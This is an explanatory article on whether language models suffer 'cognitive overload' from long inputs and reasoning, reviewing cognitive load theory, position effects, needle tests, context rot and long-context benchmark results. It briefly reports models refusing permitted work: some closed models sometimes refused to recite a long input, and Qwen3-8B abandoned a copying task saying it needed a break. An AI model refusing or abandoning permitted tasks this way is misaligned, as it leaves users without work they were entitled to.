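# Cognitive Overload in Language Models: Long Reasoning and the Use of Supplied Information

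## What would it mean for a language model to be overloaded?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People give these models long, complicated tasks and usually supply what the task requires, such as documents, rules, and sometimes a method or another model's notes. The model can still get the task wrong, for example by failing to apply a supplied rule or applying only half of it. Some researchers explain such failures as "cognitive overload", a term from educational psychology for what happens when a student has to keep more in mind at once than a human mind can hold. Nobody has settled whether anything comparable happens in a language model, and the question is hard to answer because researchers use the term to mean quite different things.

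### Tokens, context and attention

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model also writes one token at a time, adding each one to the text it uses to predict the next.

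The context window is all the text that a model can take into account at once. It includes the user's question, any instructions that an application adds without showing the user, the documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own output so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. The flagship Claude models from Anthropic hold up to a million, which the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. So a model that makes a mistake on a two-page brief has not run out of room. Overflow does happen, but it is easy to recognise because the system rejects the request with an error or the output stops at the limit, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. The worry here is what happens well before the window is full. Anthropic's guidance says that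 accuracy and recall get worse as tokens accumulate, an effect that developers call context rot.

The information in the window is separate from what the model learned in training. Training stores general knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, which do not change while the model answers a question. The model can name the capital of France from its parameters, but it needs information in the window to answer where to leave today's parcel for flat 12.

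The model uses the text in its context window through attention. For every token, it computes a list of numbers that represents the token in context. When it processes a later token, it gives each earlier one a weight, large for some and close to zero for most, and takes a weighted average of their representations. It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. The weights in each average add up to one, so giving one passage more weight leaves less for the rest. The phrase "attention budget" therefore makes some sense. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) treats this budget as the model's counterpart to human working memory.

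Models can also write intermediate text before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long trace first. The trace breaks the question into steps, and it often runs to thousands of tokens, as Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TrigReason*. Those tokens take up space in the context window like any others, so a reasoning model lengthens its own input as it works.

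### A theory about students

Cognitive load theory began as an attempt to explain why students can solve many practice problems and learn surprisingly little. John Sweller first stated the theory in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). A novice typically works by comparing the present state of the problem with the goal and looking for a move that narrows the gap. This requires holding the state, the goal, the difference between them, the available moves and any sub-goals in working memory, the store in which people hold and manipulate what they are currently thinking about. Little capacity remains for noticing the general pattern. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (1994), Sweller puts the limit of working memory at a few discrete items.

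The theory separates two sources of demand. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the problem itself, mainly the number of elements a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the problem is presented. Sweller's example is a geometry solution printed underneath its diagram. Because of the layout, the reader has to keep matching lines of text to angles in the picture, which the geometry itself doesn't require. Extraneous load causes problems mainly when intrinsic load is already high. Sweller argues that with easy material, a better layout may make no noticeable difference.

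Intrinsic load also depends on the reader. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, point out that the word "characteristics" is a single element for a fluent reader but a row of interacting squiggles for someone learning to read English.

Much of this applies directly to models. Problems differ in how many elements interact, the same problem can be presented clearly or messily, and a model's training affects which parts are easy for it. We can also test the theory's prediction that clutter hurts performance most on problems that are already hard.

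The analogy with human overload fits poorly for working memory. Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory", but a person trying to remember twelve digits will probably forget some, while a window with room for a million tokens keeps them all. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the window a "passive, read-only buffer", in contrast to human working memory, which selects and transforms what it holds.

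Models also do not seem to have a small private memory outside the text. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate runs, they then asked whether it was each of the ten numbers, 200 times per number. If a model really picked a number each time, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to 1. For eleven of the models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always answered no, whatever the number. When models did say yes, they strongly favored seven, which looks more like an answering habit than a remembered choice. At least for models of that generation, any information the model needs to retain should be in the text.

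People tend to overlook a second mismatch. Sweller's overloaded student may well get the right answer but learn less from the task. A model's parameters don't change during the task, so it has no learning of that kind to lose. Researchers who apply the theory to models count wrong answers instead of measuring learning.

Still, something that behaves like a capacity limit may exist. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of text in which the value of each key kept changing ("visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat) and asked only for the latest value of each. With 46 keys, they raised the number of updates per key from 3 to 400. Each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of points, and most of the wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. Accuracy also fell when they kept input length constant. Larger models stayed accurate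 through more updates, but the nominal size of the context window made no significant difference. Old values interfere with people's recall too, but their performance usually levels off.

Wang and Sun call this a working memory bottleneck. That reading is defensible, but it is an unusual bottleneck, because the models gave an outdated value even though the whole input, including the current value, was still in the context window. If this is overload, it is a failure to keep similar items apart and has little to do with storage space.

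### Four claims under one word

People may call a model overloaded because its input is too long, or because the problem is badly presented, with its facts out of order or surrounded by similar-looking ones. They may also mean that the model's own reasoning has grown too long. *Free()* (2026) describes traces of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on a single problem, in which models explore dead ends, repeat calculations and check their work excessively. Or they may mean that the model has been given reasoning, usually from a stronger model, that is too dense to follow.

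These claims can be true or false independently, since a one-page brief can be confusing and a long manual can be clear. The remedies also differ and can conflict. For example, spelling out the skipped steps in a dense trace makes it longer, which doesn't help if length was the problem.

Zhao and colleagues use "cognitive overload" more broadly, applying it to small reasoning models that fail at especially hard steps, such as fraction arithmetic with many intermediate results. They examined 160 traces on ten problems where small models did much worse than large ones, and found clear errors in 93 of them. The models had written about 95% of the faulty steps with extreme confidence, compared with 38% of steps overall, and Zhao and colleagues interpret that confidence as a symptom of overload. They use it to decide when to call in a larger model, and it is a useful signal for that purpose. But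 it is weak evidence of overload, because a model that had learned a wrong rule for fractions would apply it just as confidently with nothing else in its context.

The results of two other papers may also have explanations besides overload. In *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026), an audio model with added reasoning did better on multi-step tasks and worse at recognising a speaker's gender or emotion, and the paper interprets the decline as cognitive overload. But the paper compares two models, and whatever gave one of them its reasoning ability may also have made it worse at processing sound, regardless of how long its reasoning traces were. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) uses "cognitive load" for the work that a stronger model takes off a weaker one by turning parts of a job into ordinary program code. Accuracy rose with the share of the job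 that the code handled alone (a correlation of 0.72). This suggests that the code was better than the weaker model at those parts, which could be true even if the weaker model wasn't overloaded.

### Finding, using and three ways to fail

To tell the failures apart, suppose a model directs deliveries in an apartment building. Its instructions are to send every parcel to the front desk, except refrigerated parcels that arrive after 5 p.m., which go to the night porter.

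The model might ignore the exception and send everything to the desk. It might simplify it, losing the condition about time, so that every refrigerated parcel goes to the porter. Or it might misread it, keeping all the parts but connecting them wrongly, as if the porter took refrigerated parcels until 5 p.m. and the desk took them afterwards. These words describe the output as measured against the instruction, and imply nothing about effort or intention. Two test parcels are enough to tell the cases apart:

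| What happens to the exception | Refrigerated parcel, 10 a.m. | Refrigerated parcel, 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Model applies it correctly | Front desk | Night porter |
| Model ignores it | Front desk | Front desk |
| Model simplifies it | Night porter | Night porter |
| Model misreads it | Night porter | Front desk |

A tester who tries only the refrigerated evening parcel cannot tell whether a model ignored the rule or misread it, and will pass a model that has simplified the rule. Even with two parcels, the tester can miss an error. A model might drop the word "refrigerated" and send the porter everything that arrives after five, which the tester would discover only by trying an unrefrigerated evening parcel.

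A wrong delivery also doesn't show whether the model failed to find the exception or found it and failed to use it. One way to check is to ask the model to quote the rule for refrigerated parcels. If it can't, it failed to find the exception. If it quotes the exception correctly but still sends the evening parcel to the desk, it probably failed to use it. This isn't certain, because the request to quote directs the model to the exception, and nothing did so when the parcel arrived. Wang and Sun's experiment also illustrates how a model can find the wrong rule. If the building's handbook still contains last year's rule for refrigerated parcels, the model may find that one instead of the current one.

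### Holding the problem fixed

Now suppose the model copes with one exception and makes mistakes with nine. It may not be overloaded, because a longer or harder task offers more chances to go wrong, whatever the cause. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will finish ten steps without an error about 82% of the time and fifty steps about 36% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole task falls even though the last step is as easy as the first and no capacity has run out.

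Some steps can also be harder than others. A problem may call for an operation that the model never learned to do well, and the model would fail at it even under ideal conditions. Lower accuracy on harder problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of overload. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) made problems harder while keeping the overall structure of the prompt the same, and average accuracy fell by 16.9 points in mathematics and 56.6 in analogies.

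The basic test for overload therefore keeps the problem fixed and changes only the text around it. The rule, the parcel and the correct answer stay the same, but the rule appears alone in one condition and, in others, inside forty pages of staff handbook or beside a similar rule for the building next door. If the model reliably gets the parcel right when the rule is alone and often gets it wrong in the other conditions, the added text is causing the errors, since the model has shown that it can do the task. Establishing this takes many parcels and repeated runs, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. Tests of reasoning can use the same design, keeping the problem fixed while varying how long a trace the model writes, or whether it receives a trace from another model and in what form.

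A positive result still does not establish the mechanism. Research on students has the same limitation. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many early experiments did not try to measure load directly. When a teaching method that ought to reduce load improved learning, researchers counted the result as evidence for the theory.

It is also hard to change a problem's surroundings without changing the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports results from CogniLoad, a test with separate settings for length, intrinsic difficulty and the share of the text that is relevant. Length reduced the models' reasoning efficiency the most. But if the share of relevant text stays fixed, a longer puzzle contains more relevant statements to work through, so some of that loss may come from the bigger problem rather than the longer text. Similarly, shuffling a problem's sentences keeps all the facts but makes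 the solver work out their order, which could fairly be called a harder problem. Gupta and colleagues shuffled their artificial puzzles but not their real contracts and scientific papers, because they judged it difficult to shuffle those without changing the difficulty of the task.

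## How well do models find information in a long input, and does its position matter?

Moving a fact within a text is a very clean test of overload, because it changes only the order and keeps the question, facts, answer and length the same.

Liu, Lin and colleagues ran this test in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) and found that the models of the day used information well when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and badly when it was in the middle. The finding is now a poor predictor of how models look up simple facts, though long inputs still cause other problems.

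### The 2023 experiments

The first task used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia paragraph. The model received a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, meaning text that resembles the needed information but doesn't answer the question. The researchers chose them by searching Wikipedia for each question and keeping the most relevant passages that lacked the answer. They changed the position of the passage containing the answer and counted how often a correct answer appeared in the model's output.

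They also tested each model with no passages, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and with only the right passage.

| Model | No passages | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

Giving GPT-3.5-Turbo only the passage with the answer raised its accuracy by 32 points. When other passages were included, accuracy depended on that passage's position. It was highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between, which gives a U-shaped curve when plotted. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. With the passage in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages at all.

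A model that overlooked the right passage could still have answered from its training, so a lower score than with no passages suggests that the other passages led it to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. However, the prompt also told the model to answer from the search results, which would have discouraged it from using its own knowledge.

The second task used random identifiers instead of ordinary language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Because the task requires no interpretation, an error means the model failed to find the pair. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, and the lowest score was 45.6%.

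Every model did this task almost perfectly when the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so a request that comes only at the end can't influence how the model represents the list. Repeating the question made little difference for the questions with Wikipedia passages. It helped slightly when the answer came at the very beginning and hurt slightly when the answer came elsewhere.

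The U-shaped curve persisted when Liu and colleagues varied the experiment. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy, but the models still struggled with information in the middle of the input. The curve also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, in case it had learned to expect the best search results at the top, and when they tested GPT-4 on 500 of the questions. A longer context window didn't help either. When the same input fitted both the standard and the extended version of a model, the two scored almost identically.

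Not every model showed this pattern. The smallest Llama-2 model favored only the end of the input. Flan-UL2, which has a separate component that reads the input in both directions, scored only 1.9 points lower at its worst position than at its best, as long as the input was no longer than the texts it was trained on. Position bias therefore depends on how developers build and train a model, and later models could plausibly be free of it.

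People also remember the first and last items of a list best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues find the resemblance surprising because attention can in principle reach any token equally well. Here too, the whole input was still in the context window when the model answered, so describing the result in terms of memory could be misleading.

They also tested whether giving a model more search results improves its accuracy. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3, even though the larger set contained the answer more often.

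### Why needle tests flatter models

As context windows grew, developers needed a quick way to check them. They usually use a needle test, in which they hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. In the original version, from 2023, Greg Kamradt hid a sentence among essays by the investor Paul Graham. Recent models score close to 100% on such tests, which can make them seem to handle long inputs without difficulty.

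However, the question and the needle usually share wording. Suppose the question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle begins "I think the best writing tip I received from my college classmate". A model can find that sentence by matching words, much like a word processor's search function. But people with a real question about a long document often don't know what words it uses.

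A test called NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle share. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." To answer, the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and make that connection while it searches. Models do significantly worse on this test as the text grows, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025).

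Chroma also fairly points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge of this sort, so the test measures knowledge and search together. A model that had never learned where Kiasma is would fail even if Yuki's sentence were the only text it was given. The drop in accuracy as the text grows is the informative number, since a gap in knowledge would lower the score at every length.

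### The position effect fades

By 2025, newer models no longer showed the U-shape on needle tests. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Google researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the relevant document appeared, even when the input nearly filled the context window. Chroma also found no notable variation across the 11 needle positions in its main test.

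Google and Chroma have opposing commercial interests. Google sells a model with a very long window. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant excerpts so that the model doesn't have to read everything, and it benefits if developers distrust long inputs. Chroma therefore had a strong incentive to report any position effect it found.

Needle tests are easier than the 2023 task, but that is probably not the only reason the effect vanished. The 2023 models had trouble with the middle even among random passages, which is close to a needle test, and their inputs were much shorter. Thirty passages of at most 100 tokens come to about 3,000 tokens, while Chroma tested each model at lengths up to its full window.

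These results don't cover the original setting, in which convincing distractors surrounded the right passage. Google's questions were simple, and when Chroma added distractors, it scattered them at random.

### What Chroma found about length

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths in nearly 195,000 runs. Across all the experiments, accuracy fell as the input grew.

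The main experiment used two kinds of background text, Paul Graham's essays and research papers. For each, the researchers wrote one question and eight different needles that answered it. They first read the ten background passages closest to the question to check that the background didn't already answer it. The needles varied in how close they were to the question in wording and meaning. To measure this, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculated how nearly the question's list and the needle's list pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The needles for the essays scored between 0.445 and 0.775.

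In short inputs, the models did well even with the distant needles, so they could make the connection. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for distant needles than for close ones. Each question and needle stayed the same while the irrelevant text around them increased, so Chroma concludes that input size was the main cause.

Accuracy can fall as a text gets longer even if the model doesn't run out of any capacity, because a longer text has more sentences that might happen to look like the answer. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking more like the answer than the needle, the sentence that actually contains it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1% in a text of 1,000 sentences and about 39% in a text of 50,000. The chance per sentence would be higher for a needle less similar to the question, so accuracy would fall at shorter lengths, as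 Chroma found.

Chroma then planted distractors that resembled the needle. The needle was a sentence saying that the best writing tip the writer got from a college classmate was to write every week. Each of the four distractors changed a detail: the tip came from a college professor, it was the classmate's worst advice, the classmate was from high school, or the writer used to think the advice was best "but not anymore". A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors were more harmful than others, and these differences grew with the length of the input. When the researchers looked at wrong answers in one of the setups, the worst advice and the high school advice appeared most often.

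These failures are simplifying, in the sense used in the parcel example. A model that answers with the high school advice has found a passage on the right subject and kept the conditions "best", "writing" and "classmate" from the question, but dropped "college".

When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The score counts both as errors, though a user would much prefer the first.

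All 18 models found the needle more reliably when the researchers put the sentences of the background text in random order. This is surprising because an out-of-place sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Both versions contained the same sentences, so the number of lookalikes can't explain the difference. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result suggests that text that confuses a human reader won't necessarily confuse a model.

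A related experiment was inconclusive. In the essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, presumably because the off-topic needles stood out. But the needle's topic made hardly any difference in the research papers. Chroma acknowledges that two topics are too few to support a general rule.

### Chat histories and copied words

Needle tests are artificial, so Chroma also used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. It kept 306 questions and asked each one twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did considerably better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores, but a gap remained.

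One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't there, although they were. This looks like a failure to find the dates, but the task also requires reasoning about what the model finds, so some of the overall gap may come from length impairing that reasoning after a successful search.

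In the last experiment, the models only had to copy a text that repeated one word between 25 and 10,000 times and included one different word, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Every model became less accurate as the text got longer. Position mattered here, since models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in longer texts.

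This is weak evidence that models read the beginning of a text better. To put the odd word at position 9,000, a model must first write exactly 8,999 ordinary words, and adding or dropping any of them moves the odd word. At position 10, it has only nine words to get right first. The experiment also lengthens both the input and the output, so it tests sustained writing as much as reading.

At lengths of about 5,000 words and above, Qwen3-8B, a small model, sometimes abandoned the task and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Models learn to write from human text, so these statements are no more evidence of tiredness or overload than any other sentence they produce.

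### Tests that need more than one sentence

Four other tests require more than finding a single sentence. The first is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user has made several nearly identical requests, and it must reproduce the response to one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model can find all the tapir poems by matching words, but it must also work out which came second. The eight-needle version has eight such candidates. The difficulty resembles the one in Wang and Sun's experiment, where models asked for the latest value of a key often gave an earlier one.

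GraphWalks uses a graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point's name is a meaningless string of characters. The model gets a list of the arrows and a starting point, and has to do a breadth-first search, which means finding every point one arrow away, then every new point one arrow beyond those, and so on. It has to use many lines of the input in the right order, because no single line contains the answer.

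A longer GraphWalks input is a bigger graph. As Chroma points out, the task gets harder as the input gets longer, so it's difficult to say how much of a falling score is due to length alone.

In a better test, called Latent List, the model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list, with irrelevant code added to vary the input's length. Chroma notes that adding operations that cancel each other out lowers accuracy more than adding print commands. But the canceling operations aren't pure padding, since a model has to work out that they cancel.

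The questions in OOLONG are about the input as a whole. The model has to judge many separate entries and combine the results, for instance to count the complaints among several hundred messages. It can't find the total by searching, because the total isn't written anywhere. Here too, a longer input means more work and more chances for a small mistake to make the total wrong.

Of these, MRCR comes closest to testing length alone, because the conversation can grow while the number of candidates stays at eight. That makes it the most useful for measuring progress.

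### Scores at a million tokens

Progress on MRCR has been fast. When Anthropic made a million-token window generally available for Claude Opus 4.6, that model scored 78.3% on the eight-needle version at that length, as AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were below 40%. In September 2026, OpenAI published these scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor:

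| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

When the range of input lengths doubled, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost 18 points and GPT-6 Astra's by fewer than four. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI might have "vanquished" one of the field's long-running problems, which seems about right for this type of task.

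The same may not be true of every model with a window this large, because a window's size measures only how much text fits. GPT-5.4 could also take in a million tokens, but it scored less than 40% at that length. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens (TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*). Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and Gemini 4 Neon (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*) each take a million, but OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

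A high MRCR score also does not guarantee good results on tasks like GraphWalks or OOLONG, where the model has to use most of its input. In MRCR, the model only has to return one piece of text already in the conversation.

Liu and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show that its accuracy with information in the worst position is close to its accuracy with information in the best. Scores by length, like OpenAI's, don't show this directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's average would be the same whether the 26 points it lost were spread evenly through the input or concentrated in the middle. GPT-6 Astra's score leaves much less room for a hidden weakness. If the requested items were spread evenly and every lost point came from the middle third of the input, its score there would still be about 89%.

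## If the model can find the information, does length still harm how it is used?

In the parcel example, a model can quote the night porter rule correctly and still send the parcel to the front desk. Needle tests can't detect this failure, because they end once the model has found the sentence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for it by measuring separately, on the same problems, whether models could find the information and whether they could use it. They concluded that a long input makes models worse at using information even when they can find it perfectly. That is probably true of the two small models they studied most closely. The evidence on larger and newer models is much more mixed, and one of the clearer effects is that some of them check their work less when the input is long.

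### Reciting a problem and getting it wrong

Du and colleagues split short problems into two parts, the evidence (the information needed) and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between them. To make the evidence as easy as possible to find, they kept it in one block at the start of the input.

The experiments used four kinds of problem. In the simplest, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other three came from standard tests: GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU (exam questions with four options) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

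In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only exact copies. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no filler. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, so it got at least 242 problems wrong that it had got right without filler. At most 30 of those were problems it failed to copy, so it could recite at least 212 of them in full.

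Mistral-7B's result on the variable sums was even starker. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%, even though it copied 99% of the problems. However, at that length it was close to the limit of its 32,000-token window. Llama's result on GSM8K is less convincing because its recitation score fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3, so trouble finding the evidence could explain most of the loss.

"Perfect retrieval" overstates even the MMLU result. As with quoting the parcel rule, the instruction to copy the problem directed the model to the evidence. But the MMLU prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the model had to find the evidence and use it in a single step, without writing anything down. The variable sums let the model work step by step, but they have a similar weakness, because copying a list from top to bottom is easier than picking three values out of it.

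In one of the paper's examples, the model failed to use a value it had already found and written down. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and set up the right equation, but then wrote that "we do not have the value of x2".

### Blank space and hidden text

Essays might distract a model as well as lengthen its input. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with blank spaces as filler. They also tried masking, which stops the model from giving the filler any attention at all but leaves the evidence as far from the question as before. In a final version they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other. These are Llama's losses, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens:

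| Task | Accuracy with no filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

(The no-filler scores come from the essay experiment. They differed by a point or two in the others.)

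On the variable sums, replacing essays with spaces nearly halved the loss, and moving the evidence next to the question more than halved what remained. On MMLU, neither change made much difference, and Llama lost about 20 points every time. The MMLU row is the best support for the claim that length alone does harm.

The masking column shows that masking the filler lowered Llama's score on GSM8K more than the visible essays did. This is odd, because if masking only removed a distraction, it should never do more damage than leaving the filler visible.

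Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a reason to distrust the masking test. Liu repeated the test on MMLU with two other models and again saw losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu then tried masking on a simple lookup, in which the model had to return a "secret code" stated somewhere in the input. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler left unmasked, a small Qwen model lost no accuracy. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell by 46 points. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that mark where tokens are, and such gaps don't occur in training. So a loss under masking can't be taken as a measure of the harm done by length.

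Blank space may be a poor control too. The same Qwen model scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues chose spaces because they carry little information, but thousands of spaces in a row may be more unusual input for a model than an essay.

These objections don't apply to the essay results, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, where Llama's losses were largest. For lookups, it seems clear that the filler's content matters more than its length. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format as the needed one, some of which gave the queried code a different value, the Qwen model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The models Wang and Sun tested had the same trouble with outdated values.

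### Copying out the evidence first

If a model can recite the evidence from a long input but can't use it, one remedy is to have it recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recited text. Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral on GSM8K. On inputs with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% Mistral scored with no filler.

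A small part of that gain probably has nothing to do with length, since the remedy also raised the no-filler score to 76.2%. The remedy shortens the input, removes the distracting text and puts the evidence beside the question all at once, so we can't tell which of these changes helped, though that hardly matters to someone who just wants the right answer.

The harder limitation is that the model must pick out the right evidence. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on questions that required choosing among many documents, such as what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are. Under the remedy, the model first had to copy out the passages about those two films. On the harder of two question sets, the remedy raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000 tokens. The last figure is still well below the 71.2% that GPT-4o scored at 4,000 tokens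 without the remedy. If length had been the only problem, copying out the evidence should have closed that gap. Presumably the model sometimes copied the wrong documents and so could not answer correctly from them.

### Larger models lose less

Du and colleagues gave three models whose weights are not public the version with spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o got every variable sum right at every length, but at 30,000 tokens it lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 also got every sum right, and its GSM8K score was higher with the spaces than without them, by 8.6 points at 15,000 tokens and 6.2 at 30,000. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000, which is hard to explain by a steady effect of length. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

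The Claude results are best left out. The rows for variable sums and HumanEval are identical, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. On MMLU, Claude's reported accuracy falls to 14.6%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, so Claude may have answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

The researchers also didn't test recitation in the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input. The paper therefore shows how the spaces affected these models' accuracy, but not whether the models could still find the evidence.

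### Retests on newer models

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put whole GSM8K problems at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with worked solutions. Nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 86% and 100%. For the five models also tested without filler, scores at 64,000 tokens were within 6 points of the originals, some higher and some lower. This seems to be only weak evidence against the earlier finding that length reduces accuracy even when the evidence is next to the question. In that earlier work, Llama lost only 7.1 points on GSM8K with the evidence in that position, which would be three or four problems out of the 50 used per condition here.

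Accuracy fell much more when the problem was in the middle of the filler. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%. But when the filler was ordinary prose, it did no worse with the problem in the middle than at the end. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so the models had probably solved the wrong problem. The four newest models did better when the filler was worked solutions, but they still lost 16 to 56 points when it was unanswered questions. An input full of open questions makes it unclear which one the model should answer, and that can happen in a short input too.

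*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) comes closest to a retest on leading models of 2026. The researchers placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Some other models changed more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a test of factual recall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

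The averages hid large changes in scores on individual questions. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but 26.2 on the tenth of questions where its score fell most, after a correction for random variation between runs. Gains on other questions offset part of that loss, and for most models and benchmarks the gains and losses nearly canceled out. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on that benchmark. This is a reliability problem for anyone who needs a particular answer to be right, but it doesn't look much like overload, because a model short of capacity should mostly get worse.

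Extra text can even help. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Adding filler after the problem, such as a row of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. The filler was far shorter than Du and colleagues' 30,000 tokens, but the result shows that irrelevant tokens don't always harm performance.

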